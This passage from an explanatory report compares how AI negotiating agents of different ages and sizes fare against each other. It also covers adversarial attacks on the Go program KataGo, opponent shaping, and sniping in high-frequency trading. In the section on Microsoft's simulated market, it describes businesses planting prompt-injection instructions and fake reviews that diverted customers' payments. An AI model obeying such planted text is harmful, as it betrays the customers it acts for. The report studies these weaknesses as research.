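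Zhu and colleagues also isolated the effect of size by testing six versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The larger versions got better prices both as buyers and as sellers, whether they bargained with each other or with DeepSeek-R1.

### Bigger gains, less evenly shared

A stronger agent can also benefit a weaker one, because it may find deals that two weak agents would miss. Whether the weaker agent ends up ahead depends on how much of the extra gain the stronger one keeps.

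In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues had more than 30 models play over 5,000 games in which they divided up items, bargained over a treaty or decided how to spend a shared budget. As models became more capable, the players' combined gains grew, and so did the amount that stronger agents took from weaker ones. Zhang and colleagues report that play changed from fair to exploitative among the leading models of the time. Inequality between the players did less harm to treaty bargaining than to the other two games.

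To see how both parts of that result can be true, suppose two old agents reach a deal worth 32 out of a possible 40 and take 16 each. One owner upgrades, and the new agent finds a deal worth the full 40. If it keeps 22, the old agent's owner gets 18 and is better off than before. If it keeps 26, the old agent's owner gets 14 and is worse off because of the other side's upgrade, even though the deal is worth more in total.

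Zhang and colleagues measured each model's capability by its rating on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The rating reflects general quality rather than age or size. They also varied how much the models reasoned before acting and found that more reasoning did not reliably lead to better bargains.

A tournament run by researchers mostly at Yale shows most clearly how the better agents bargain. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) paired five leading models in all 25 combinations of buyer and seller. Each pair negotiated over the same 600 products from Craigslist and Amazon, for 15,000 negotiations in all. The agents could write freely to each other but made binding offers through a separate command, so the researchers could score every deal automatically without guessing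 whether a price mentioned in conversation was an offer.

They scored the agents by their share of the surplus. In the machine-part example, a price of 95 gives the buyer 12.5%.

In the tournament, the model that won the highest share of the surplus also reached agreement most often, though hard bargaining might be expected to lead to fewer deals. As a seller, it opened far above cost and then lowered its price gradually. The most accommodating model, which conceded quickly, had the lowest share of the surplus and the lowest rate of agreement as a buyer. All five models had received the same instructions, including expert advice to open ambitiously and make smaller and smaller concessions, so the difference in results came from how well they followed the instructions.

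Bergemann and colleagues interpret the winning approach as price discrimination, or charging each buyer what it will pay. A seller of the machine part might open at 140 and come down in steps. A buyer that jumps to 95 reveals that it can afford 95, while one that creeps up from 50 might get the part for 75. The seller can follow the same plan with both without knowing which model either buyer runs on, because it can tell from their offers which one concedes quickly.

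The weaker models did well only on expensive items, where a wide gap between the two limits left room for mistakes. The stronger models kept a similar share whether an item cost $20 or $2,000. An owner who tests an old agent on large purchases might therefore miss how badly it handles small ones.

### Deals that lose money

An agent can also accept a deal that is worse than no deal. Zhu and colleagues found buyers that went over their budgets or paid more than the retail price, and sellers that accepted less than the wholesale cost. Some pairs kept bargaining without reaching an agreement. Buyers with large budgets settled sooner than buyers with small ones and got smaller discounts on the same products, although their instructions were to get the lowest possible price. A larger budget can therefore raise the price an agent pays, even if the agent never mentions it.

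Liang and Xu compared how often their models accepted contracts that lost money for one side. For example, if the manufacturer, whose costs are 30 a unit, agrees to supply 40 units for 1,100, it loses 100 because the goods cost 1,200 to make. The three models from the previous generation accepted a loss-making contract in 19.2% of negotiations. The mid-tier current models did so in 0.6%, and the top-tier ones never did.

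This is one of the few results that compare generations, but each model in that part of the study negotiated with a copy of itself, so the older models agreed to bad contracts without a newer agent tricking them. A newer agent could exploit the same errors, and Liang and Xu conclude that a firm using a model that makes such errors needs software that checks the profit on every contract before it becomes binding.

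Newer models can make this mistake too. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) tested agents selling to several possible buyers, and even some leading models sold below cost in as many as 38.3% of negotiations. Training an agent specifically for this kind of selling removed the error, and that agent never sold below cost in 256 test negotiations.

The tournament by Bergemann and colleagues had far fewer losses. When a profitable deal was possible, each model broke its own price limit less than 1% of the time. In a third of the cases, the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so any deal would have hurt at least one of them. Even in those cases, buyers broke their limits in at most 0.4% of negotiations, and sellers did so in 0% (o3) to 2.3% (GPT-4.1).

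The instructions may explain part of the contrast. Bergemann and colleagues required every agent to calculate its own gain before it acted, whereas Liang and Xu left out most safeguards to see what the models would do without them. The tasks also differed in difficulty, since checking one price against a limit is easier than working out whether a contract for 40 units will be profitable when demand is uncertain.

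### How much the instructions matter

Project Deal offers little evidence that instructions can make up for a weaker model. Some participants had asked for a tough negotiator and others for a friendly one. Tough sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the advantage shrank to about $1 (p = 0.275). Tough buyers didn't pay less than others. However, participants chose their own instructions, whereas models were assigned at random, so this comparison is less convincing than the one between models.

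Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested the same idea under tighter control. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. Afterwards, Anthropic reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected an agent's results more than the instructions did.

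A larger problem in Project Swap was that the agents knew too little about their owners. Each participant had ranked ten books. After a five-minute chat, the agents put 61% of pairs of books in the same order as their owners had, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, and found that the agents traded well with what they knew. But an agent that gets about two pairs in five wrong can negotiate successfully for a book its owner doesn't want.

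Other researchers have found that prompts matter a good deal. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had different people write instructions for the same model. According to Liang and Xu, differences between the people carried over into the agents' results and even grew. Anthropic acknowledges that its finding is "somewhat in tension" with this result. In the MIT-led contest that Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) describe in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, participants competed by designing and refining prompts, and their strategies strongly affected the results.

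These findings are compatible because the experiments varied different things. Contestants who spend time improving a prompt will produce a wider range of instructions than employees who answer a few interview questions. An experiment that varies the prompts widely and holds the model fixed will show that prompts matter. Project Deal varied the model sharply but the prompts much less.

Liang and Xu told each agent how patient to be by giving it a discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, a deal made one round later is worth 90% as much to the agent. With 0.4, it is worth 40%. These settings accounted for 90% of the variation in the surplus split that was due to the experiment's design. The model's capability, the level of demand and who made the first offer accounted for the other 10%.

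That figure is probably larger because the patience settings ranged widely, from 0.4 to 0.9, and both agents knew each other's setting. In an ordinary negotiation, each side would have to infer the other's patience from its behaviour. Still, an owner in a hurry can easily add a line telling an agent to bargain as if it had plenty of time. The owner of an old agent might reduce its disadvantage this way, at least until the other side adds the same line.

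The format of a negotiation can affect the outcome as much as the wording of a prompt. When Liang and Xu stopped two copies of GPT-5-mini from writing messages and allowed only numerical offers, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3%.

### Stronger models that came off worse

A more capable model's advantage is less dependable when the two sides use models from different companies. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's top model in Liang and Xu's study, realized 98.7% of the possible surplus when it bargained with itself, so it could reach efficient deals. But when it sold to top models from OpenAI and Google, it kept only 27% of the surplus. Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% as a seller and 67% as a buyer.

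Bargaining between Qwen models seems to favour the buyer. When they bargained with copies of themselves, buyers got an average of 70% of the surplus, compared with 50% when Google's models did the same and 40% when OpenAI's did. A firm could therefore replace its old selling agent with a more capable model from another company and get a smaller share. Liang and Xu gave all the models similar prompts, and different instructions might change these tendencies.

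The more capable models also took longer to agree, with the top tier averaging 3.25 rounds and the previous generation 2.75. If there is no penalty for delay, the extra rounds are worthwhile, because the top models realized 98.9% of the surplus and the older ones 91%. When Liang and Xu included a penalty for delay, an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, ranked first. It kept 79.3% of the possible value, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.2 and 50.8% for Qwen3-Max. A round between two agents takes only seconds, so the penalty would rarely be this heavy in practice, but it could matter when a person has to approve each offer or when the goods are losing value.

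More parameters didn't guarantee a better price either. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 captured more of the surplus as a seller than a later 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, scoring 0.346 against 0.264. But Llama closed fewer deals, 75% against 90.6%, and sold below cost in 16.4% of negotiations, against 2.3% for Qwen3. The better choice for an owner depends on whether another safeguard catches sales below cost.

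*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) tested more recent models, which ran a simulated online business for a year and bargained with suppliers that followed set styles of behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, keeping 81% of the bargaining range on average, and Kimi K2.6 did worst with 60%. The average result depended much more on the model than on the supplier's style. But when the style changed, a model could move as many as thirteen places in the ranking of 18.

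The same experiment suggests a limit to the theory that an agent can benefit from refusing to budge. The 48 suppliers that conceded least were about 11% of the 424 honest suppliers, but received only 4.8% of the money that the agents spent with honest suppliers. A stubborn seller may get a good price on each sale and still earn less overall, because buyers with other choices go elsewhere.

### Sorting the results by age

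Release dates show that little of this evidence is about old agents facing new ones. The table lists the comparisons for which the dates are clear.

| Source | Models compared | Released | Main difference | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | November and October 2025 | Size | Opus |
| Zhu and colleagues | Six sizes of Qwen2.5 | All September 2024 | Size | The larger ones |
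| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and three newer OpenAI models | 2023 and April 2025 | Age and design | The 2025 models |
| Bergemann and colleagues | Five leading models | March to June 2025 | Developer and design | One that opened high and conceded gradually |
| Liang and Xu | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini | December and August 2025 | Mostly size | GPT-5.2 |
| *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* | Qwen3 with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters | August and April 2025 | Newer against larger | The newer, smaller one |

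The comparison with GPT-3.5 has the widest age gap, and the old and new models bargained directly with each other. The three newer models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, ranked highest for bargaining strength. o3 and o4-mini reason at length before answering. GPT-4.1 doesn't, yet it made the most profit as a seller, so extra reasoning can't fully explain the newer models' advantage. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of these models, so part of the advantage could still be due to size.

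The last row compares an older, larger model with a newer, smaller one. The 30-billion-parameter model, with its reasoning switched off, sold below cost in 45.3% of negotiations. The 4-billion-parameter version released a few months later did so in 9.8%. On the paper's overall score, the newer model got −0.04 and the older one −0.37. The difference in size is smaller than it looks, because the larger model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time. Both models sold to the same kind of buyers rather than to each other, so the results measure their skill, not how much one took from the other.

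The previous-generation models in Liang and Xu's study also varied in strength. GPT-4o-mini, from July 2024, realized 84.6% of the possible surplus when it bargained with itself, and Qwen2.5-14B, from September 2024, realized 89.8%. Neither reasons before answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, can reason, and it realized 98.7%, about as much as the newest models. Much of the apparent effect of age in this study may therefore come from the arrival of models that reason. If so, the loss from keeping an old agent would depend less on how old it is than on whether it predates those models.

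AI companies have since replaced many of the models in these experiments. *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), a Yale notice carried by Newsroom America on December 5, 2026, describes a study of five leading models. The details match the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, which used only models from the first half of 2025, including the now-retired Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The agents' skills have also improved. *PieArena* (February 2026), which used business-school negotiation cases and 167 sessions between people, found that the leading models could already negotiate at the level of MBA students. In a single week around the start of September, OpenAI released GPT-6, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash (Marie, 2026, *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*). Every model named in the experiments above is older than these.

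Tests of a 2024 model remain useful to an owner whose agent still runs on it, because the model still makes the same kinds of offers and the same mistakes. But the stronger opponents in those tests are out of date. The newest models that GPT-4o-mini faced in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues were from April 2025, and in Liang and Xu's main comparison, GPT-4o-mini bargained only with itself.

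## Experiments that attack an agent whose behaviour is fixed

In most of the bargaining experiments above, the better negotiator did well without having met its opponent before. A rival can also practise against one particular agent until it finds a weakness. If that agent's behaviour is fixed, the weakness will remain, and the rival may not need to be good against any other agent.

The board game Go shows how large the difference can be. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat the Go program KataGo by two games to one, but only with a head start of two stones, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). A few years earlier, a Go expert on a research team gave an older version of KataGo a head start of nine stones and still won. The expert, who was no stronger a player than Shin, had learned a trick from software trained to beat KataGo.

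### Beating a Go program without being good at Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, and trained a second program, the attacker, against that copy. The attacker started by playing randomly and learned only from its own moves. It couldn't see KataGo's parameters, but when planning ahead it could query the copy for its move in any position. To give the attacker a chance of winning early in training, the team started it against old, weak versions of KataGo and moved up to stronger ones.

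The first attacker won 99.9% of its games by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The trick worked mainly when KataGo didn't look ahead. After the team gave KataGo a rule against passing early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the repaired program. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of games against KataGo at a setting far stronger than the best human players, and training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker still won 36 out of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move,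 which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

This attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but human amateurs easily beat the attacker. Wang and colleagues looked for this kind of loop because it distinguishes an attacker that exploits one opponent from one that simply plays better.

People could copy the method because it is a general plan rather than a memorized list of moves. The expert on the team learned it from records of the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Amateurs have also used it to beat Go programs, according to *Beyond the Board*, a post about later work on the same weakness.

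The attacker did much worse against programs it hadn't trained on. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs. The expert, who understood why the trick worked, could adapt it and beat Leela Zero as well.

### Why the repairs did not last

In December 2022, KataGo's training began to include a few games that started from ring positions. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of 50 games against a new version that searched only a little way ahead. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker about 50% more, and it won 47% of games against the same version, even when KataGo searched much further ahead.

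*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against freshly trained attackers. The first was KataGo's continuing practice on ring positions. The second was nine rounds of training an attacker and then training KataGo to resist it. The third was a Go program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network from KataGo's.

| Defence | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
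|---|---|---|
| KataGo's own repairs, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo's own repairs, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows involve different attackers, so they can't be used to rank the defences. But the repairs made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round version won only 4% when that version examined 4,096 positions per move.

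The nine rounds also come closer than most experiments to testing old agents against new ones. Tseng and colleagues played every attacker against every version of KataGo. New attackers generally beat all the older versions, and new versions that looked ahead a little generally beat all the older attackers. An ordinary upgrade might not help as much, because each new version of KataGo had trained against the previous attacker.

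Finding the attacks took about 18 times as much computation as repairing KataGo, but each repair worked only against attacks the defender had already seen. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explained that rings can vary in size, in what they enclose and in how they connect to other groups. They rarely come up when KataGo plays itself, so after practice on one kind it still makes errors with many others.

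The newest version that Tseng and colleagues attacked is from May 2024, and KataGo's training has continued since then. Shin's match provides little evidence about whether the weakness remains, because Shin won the deciding game by 11.5 points in a quiet contest over territory, with no sign of the ring trick.

### Training negotiators against a frozen opponent

Researchers now train language models to negotiate in a similar way. Bergemann and colleagues, who ran the 15,000-negotiation tournament, also trained Alibaba's Qwen model against a fixed GPT-4.1. Qwen first imitated sample negotiations. It then bargained over each item eight times, and the training favoured the attempts that scored above average. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) describes seller models of several sizes that trained against a fixed buyer on contracts with seven to ten terms.

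A model trained like this may become a better negotiator in general, or it may just learn the habits of its training partner. Testing it against other opponents, as Wang and colleagues did in Go, can show which has happened. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a trained model with 30 billion parameters captured more than twice the surplus that far larger models did, including GPT-5.4. Its skill carried over to stronger opponents it had not met in training. Unlike the Go attacker, it seems to have learned a general skill. Both old agents and many newer ones would lose money to such a negotiator.

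Some agents have habits so simple that a rival would hardly need training to exploit them. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) examined how a small model bargained before and after training. The untrained model often gave way quickly when the other side resisted. In one case the list price was $275 and the model's target was $209. It opened at $209, so it could not concede anything without exceeding its target, and it eventually paid $275. A seller's agent could exploit this buyer just by refusing its first few offers. After training, the model used phrases such as "final offer" much more often.

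### Shaping an agent that learns

An agent that learns from its deals is harder to study, but a rival can influence what it learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping, and they are looking for ways to train the kind of planner described earlier in the theory of steering.

The best-known early method is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), from 2018. An ordinary learner adjusts its own strategy *x* to raise its payoff *V*(*x*, *y*), treating the rival's strategy *y* as given. LOLA instead tries to raise

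*V*(*x*, *y* + Δ*y*(*x*))

where Δ*y*(*x*) is the change that the rival's next round of learning will make in response to *x*.

Suppose a buyer's agent buys the machine part once a week. It first offers 70, then raises its offer by 1 after each refusal and keeps it the same after each sale. The seller's reservation price is 60. A seller that accepts every week earns 10 each time, or 520 over a year. One that refuses for 20 weeks and then accepts 90 for the remaining 32 earns 960. But a seller that looks only one week ahead will never start refusing, because refusing gives up 10 now to gain only 1 next week.

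*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) describes LOLA as short-sighted in this way, and LOLA also has to know the rival's learning rule. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (2022) avoids both problems by treating the whole series of games as one long game. The shaper tries different ways of playing, sees how the rival changes between games, and learns what works best over the series.

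Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted the model-free approach to language models, using two copies of Google's small Gemma 2 model. The copies played simple games of 20 rounds, such as the prisoner's dilemma. One copy learned after every game. The other, the shaper, learned only after five games, from its total score, and could see a running tally of past results. When both copies were ordinary learners, they ended up defecting against each other. The shaper steered its opponent into outcomes it could exploit in the prisoner's dilemma and two other competitive games. In games where the players' interests were closer, shaping helped both sides.

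These players chose between only two moves, so their task was simpler than negotiating a contract. The copies started out identical, so the shaper's advantage came from its training, not from age or size. Many deployed agents can't be shaped this way because they run on pinned models, whose parameters don't change between deals. An agent that keeps notes on past deals and uses them to set its next offer might be easier to shape.

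### Microsoft's simulated market

In both Go and the shaping experiment, the attacker practised against its victim. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested simpler tricks, written in advance, in a market that Microsoft built for experiments. Assistant agents shopped for 100 simulated customers among 300 simulated businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The assistants could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay.

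Each customer wanted certain items and features, such as live music, and got no value from an order that lacked even one of them. An order with everything was worth twice the average price of its items. If that average was $20, the order was worth $40, so a customer who paid $18 gained $22. A customer who paid $18 for the same meal without the music they wanted lost the full $18.

Every model strongly preferred the first offer it received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time. In some tests, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose it. GPT-4.1 was the least biased, but even in its best test it took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. This bias costs the customer money only when a later offer is better. If offers arrive in the order $18, $16 and $14, for example, taking the first costs $4 more than taking the last. A seller's agent can therefore benefit by replying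 quickly, even if it doesn't bargain well. Switching from GPT-4o to Sonnet 4.5, which came out more than a year later, would not have fixed the problem.

When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Customers lost the least with GPT-4o, the oldest of the three models, although the researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. They suspect that assistants given longer lists contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept an early offer from one of them.

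Bansal and colleagues also had some businesses put misleading text in their descriptions, including fake credentials, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors and planted instructions (prompt injection). They then compared how much money went to these businesses.

| Model | Released | Response to the tricks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | Vulnerable to several, especially planted instructions |
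| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Mostly resisted them |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | Mostly resisted them, with some weakness to the stronger planted instructions |
| Qwen3-4B | August 2025 | Very vulnerable, including to fake credentials and reviews |
| GPT-OSS-20B | August 2025 | Very vulnerable, including to fake credentials and reviews |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Resisted nearly all of them |

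With the three vulnerable models, planted instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. A newer generation helped OpenAI's customers who moved from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. But Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B are newer than GPT-4.1 and did much worse. Both are small open-weight models, so an owner who replaced GPT-4o with one of them to save money could have ended up with a newer agent that was easier to cheat. (Qwen3-14B sent dishonest businesses little money, but mainly because it rarely managed to pay anyone.)

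Sonnet 4.5 did well against a handful of tricks, but nobody had tailored them to it. The repaired KataGo also resisted the old attacker completely until Wang and colleagues trained that attacker further.

### What an attack costs outside the laboratory

Wang and colleagues' second attacker needed 2,223 days of computing on a single graphics processor, or about six years, but losing practice games did it no other harm. A seller that practised on a real buyer's agent could lose a sale with each failed attempt, and it might need many attempts. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, each training step used 128 negotiations. The agent's owner could well notice that many odd negotiations.

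Practising on a rented copy of the model avoids those losses, but the Go attacker's poor results against unfamiliar programs suggest that a tactic can work much less well if the copy differs from the real agent. Simple habits are easier to find. Two Norwegian day traders, for example, worked out by hand how the brokerage Timber Hill's software adjusted its prices.

The owner may also replace the agent before the attacker recovers the cost of developing the attack. If a trick costs 15,000 to develop and raises the price of the machine part from 80 to 95, the seller needs 1,000 sales to break even. The owner may not notice an overpriced purchase, though a lost game of Go would be obvious. None of these experiments measured how many deals an attacker would get before the owner reacted, and Bansal and colleagues point out that the agents in their market didn't learn from earlier deals.

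Many owners also use the same models. If the trick works on every buyer's agent that runs a particular model, the seller can recover its 15,000 from 1,000 buyers, each of whom overpays only once.

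## What trading records show about fast and slow firms

Laboratory attacks show what one agent can do to another, but not how much money changes hands in a working market. Stock exchanges can help answer that question, because programs of different speeds have traded there for decades and the exchanges' computers answer every message they receive. The fastest programs belong to high-frequency trading firms, whose profit depends on reacting within thousandths or millionths of a second. Nobody records how old a firm's software is, so trading data provide evidence about speed, and partly about skill at spotting patterns, but not about age.

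### How failed orders reveal a race

Most researchers who study exchanges use the list of trades and the order book, which is the running list of standing offers to buy and sell. When several firms race to take an outdated offer, these records show only the winner. The losers' requests arrive after the offer is gone and don't change the book, so the race looks like an ordinary trade.

But the exchange does reply to the losers. A sniper normally sends an "immediate-or-cancel" order, which must trade at once or not at all. If it arrives too late, the exchange replies that the order has expired. An owner who tries to withdraw a quote too late gets a similar reply. Aquilina and colleagues realized that these failure messages indicate a race. Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to get them the London Stock Exchange's complete message traffic for 43 trading days between August and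 October 2015. The data contained about 2.2 billion messages for the 350 largest listed companies, timed to the microsecond (a millionth of a second).

Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants went for the same share at the same price and at least one succeeded and one failed. The messages also had to arrive too close together for the second sender to have been reacting to the first, usually within about 200 microseconds. If messages arrived at random, one of the 100 largest shares would have fewer than four such coincidences a day, or about 13 if the whole day were as busy as its busiest half-hour. They found an average of 537 races a day per share, roughly one a minute.

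The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the first message to reach the exchange lost, because the exchange's entry computers vary slightly in how long they take to pass messages on. Races in a large company's shares took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for about 22% of trading by value. The next 250 companies averaged 70 races a day each, and these races accounted for 17% of trading.

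### Who wins the races

Six firms won 82% of the races. They also sent the first losing message in 87% of the races, since they mostly raced one another. They often finished microseconds apart.

Traders call standing offers "liquidity", because they let other people trade at once. The table divides the value traded in races by who had posted the offer and who traded against it. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

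| | A top-six firm had posted the offer | Another firm had posted it |
|---|---|---|
| A top-six firm traded against it | 32% | 48% |
| Another firm traded against it | 11% | 10% |

The top six firms took about 80% of the liquidity in races and supplied 42%. Nearly half of all race trading consisted of a top-six firm taking a slower firm's offer, and only 11% consisted of a slower firm taking a top-six firm's offer. Four of the six took five times as much liquidity as they supplied, while the other two supplied more than they took.

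Slower firms tried to cancel in only 8% of the races that involved their quotes, against 35% for the top six firms. Aquilina and colleagues' best guess is that a slower firm has already been notified of the trade by the time it works out that its quote is stale. Slower firms may also accept these losses because the average race costs so little.

Speed helped the fast firms mainly by letting them take others' stale offers, and it protected their own offers less than one might expect. Measured against the market price ten seconds later, the top six lost about £170 on every £1 million of liquidity they supplied in races, and the other firms lost £193. Outside races, the top six earned £35 per million and the others £15. Across all trading, the top six lost £9 per million and the others £30. These results are close to the theory's prediction that a slow market maker will break even, particularly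 since the market-wide average is slightly positive when measured against the price one second later.

In about one race in eight, somebody had improved the price within the previous 100 microseconds in a way that invited others to trade, so the race didn't begin with a stale quote. Aquilina and colleagues connect this pattern with a theory by Li, Wang and Ye about the algorithms that carry out large orders for investors. Such an algorithm might raise its bid to attract a seller, and fast firms then race to sell to it. In races that followed a price change, firms outside the top six supplied 71% of the liquidity, compared with 58% in races generally. The algorithm trades at a price it set, so it may have lost nothing by attracting the race. It could still overpay if its rule raises the bid further than necessary.

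### From £2 a race to $5 billion a year

The average race was worth about £2 to the winner, or slightly more than half a tick per share. A tick is the smallest step by which a price can move. But 29% of races showed a loss for the winner when the researchers compared the race price with the market price ten seconds later.

At £1.95 each, the 537 daily races in one large company's shares were worth about £1,050. Races across all 350 companies were worth about £132,000 a day, or 0.42 basis points (hundredths of 1%) of the roughly £3.2 billion traded. The figure rises to 0.53 if the cost is spread over only the trading outside races. At that rate, somebody who buys £10,000 of shares pays about 53 pence, and a fund that trades £1 billion pays £53,400. Aquilina and colleagues consider the smaller sum too little for ordinary households to worry about, but they estimate that trading would be 17%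 cheaper without sniping.

Race profits in London rose and fell with the amount of trading, which accounted for 81% of their day-to-day variation, so the cost per pound traded stayed roughly constant. To estimate the worldwide cost, Aquilina and colleagues applied the London rate of 0.42 basis points to share trading on nearly all the world's exchanges in 2018. This gives $4.8 billion for the year, which implies about $114 trillion of trading. Allowing for how much prices moved that year lowers the estimate only to $4.7 billion. For 2020, when the pandemic brought heavy trading and large price swings, the estimate is $6.5 billion based on trading volume alone and $7.0 billion after allowing for price movements.

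The definition of a race affects the estimate much more than the choice between these methods does. If messages must arrive within 50 microseconds of each other, the 2018 figure falls to $2.3 billion. With a window of 3 milliseconds, which includes less advanced firms, it rises to $8.4 billion, and races account for 44% of London trading instead of 21%.

The calculation also assumes that other exchanges resemble London's in 2015. American shares trade on 16 exchanges at once, so a price change on one can leave stale quotes on all the others. The world total includes some trading in opening and closing auctions, which should ideally be excluded. It omits futures, bonds, currencies and private trading venues where sniping does happen. For these reasons, "a few billion dollars a year" is a safer estimate than any exact figure. The London data are also more than a decade old, and by 2021 firms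 were measuring their races in billionths of a second.

### Being faster than the others

London's message data show who won the races but not what a firm earns from its speed over several years. In *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017) used the Swedish regulator's records of every trade in 25 large Swedish shares from 2010 to 2014, including the traders' names. They identified 16 high-frequency firms and estimated each firm's reaction time from how soon it could trade after someone else accepted one of its standing offers.

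A firm's speed rank mattered more to its earnings than its reaction time. Firms outside the five fastest earned about 10,900 kronor a day in these shares, or $1,400 at the exchange rate at the end of 2014. Firms in the top five earned another 15,500 kronor, and the very fastest earned 24,600 more on top of that, for a total of about 51,000. Once the researchers accounted for rank, a firm's speed in microseconds made no clear difference. The fastest firms earned more because they reached more of the opportunities first, though they didn't earn reliably more per krona traded.

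These results suggest that a firm that led in 2010 and then stopped upgrading would probably have dropped out of the top five by 2014, even though its software worked as well as before. The fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014, and the rest of the top five, which started at more than 1,280, had nearly caught up by then. If the firm that stopped upgrading had earned the average for its rank in each year, its revenue would have fallen by nearly four-fifths. This figure is only an illustration, because no firm in the study is known to have led and then stopped upgrading.

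Baron and colleagues also looked for firms whose speed rank changed for an outside reason. In 2011 and 2012 the Stockholm exchange offered faster connections to firms that kept their computers beside its own. Three firms moved up the ranking around these dates and four moved down. The firms that moved up improved their revenue and trading volume more than the others did. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, since there were only seven cases.

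Slow firms could still be profitable. The average reaction time of high-frequency firms, which mostly reflects the slower ones, stayed near 25 milliseconds for all five years, and some firms apparently competed on something other than speed. New firms were typically slower than established ones, earned less and were more likely to leave the market. A new firm is not the same as a new generation of software, but entering the market later did not make a firm stronger.

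The fast firms cost other traders little. Their total revenue was between 0.11 and 0.43 basis points of everyone else's trading, depending on the month. That is similar to the London figure, although it includes everything the fast firms earned, not just their winnings from races. The rate rose slightly over the five years, even though ordinary competition should have pushed it down as new firms entered and everyone got faster. In the sniping model, the prize stays the same size however many fast firms compete for it.

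The losses also seem to have been spread across many kinds of trader. In an early draft based on American data, Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko found that in August 2010 fast firms' profits came mainly from traders they classed as "opportunistic", but also from institutions, small investors and slower market makers.

### Trading around a large order

A pension fund that wants $2 million of a company's shares usually can't buy them all at once without driving up the price, so its broker's software splits the purchase into small trades spread over hours or days. Other traders who recognize the pattern can buy ahead of the remaining trades, which takes inference more than speed.

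Van Kervel and Menkveld (2017), in *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders*, followed 5,136 such orders in Swedish shares between 2011 and early 2013. The orders came from two mutual funds, a pension fund and a sovereign wealth fund. The average order was worth $2.2 million and was carried out in 156 trades. The Stockholm exchange published who traded with whom at the time, so the researchers could see what ten of Europe's largest high-frequency firms did during each order.

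At first the fast firms took the other side. When an institution was buying, they sold, and as a group they were about $20,000 short after several hours. If the order was still going after seven hours of trading, they changed direction. They began buying too, and eventually held about $300,000 of the same shares. Only about a sixth of the purchases and a tenth of the sales lasted long enough for this to happen. On comparable days without such an order, the fast firms also traded against price movements, but they didn't switch sides in the same way. (The difference was clearer for purchases than for sales.)

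Brunnermeier and Pedersen's predators, by contrast, trade alongside the victim from the start, and the price bounces back afterwards. In Sweden, the fast firms joined late, and most of the price change remained a day after the order ended. The change was also larger for the orders that the fast firms joined most heavily. Van Kervel and Menkveld conclude that the institutions were buying because they had good information, and that the fast firms needed hours to detect this and then followed them, a practice researchers call back-running.

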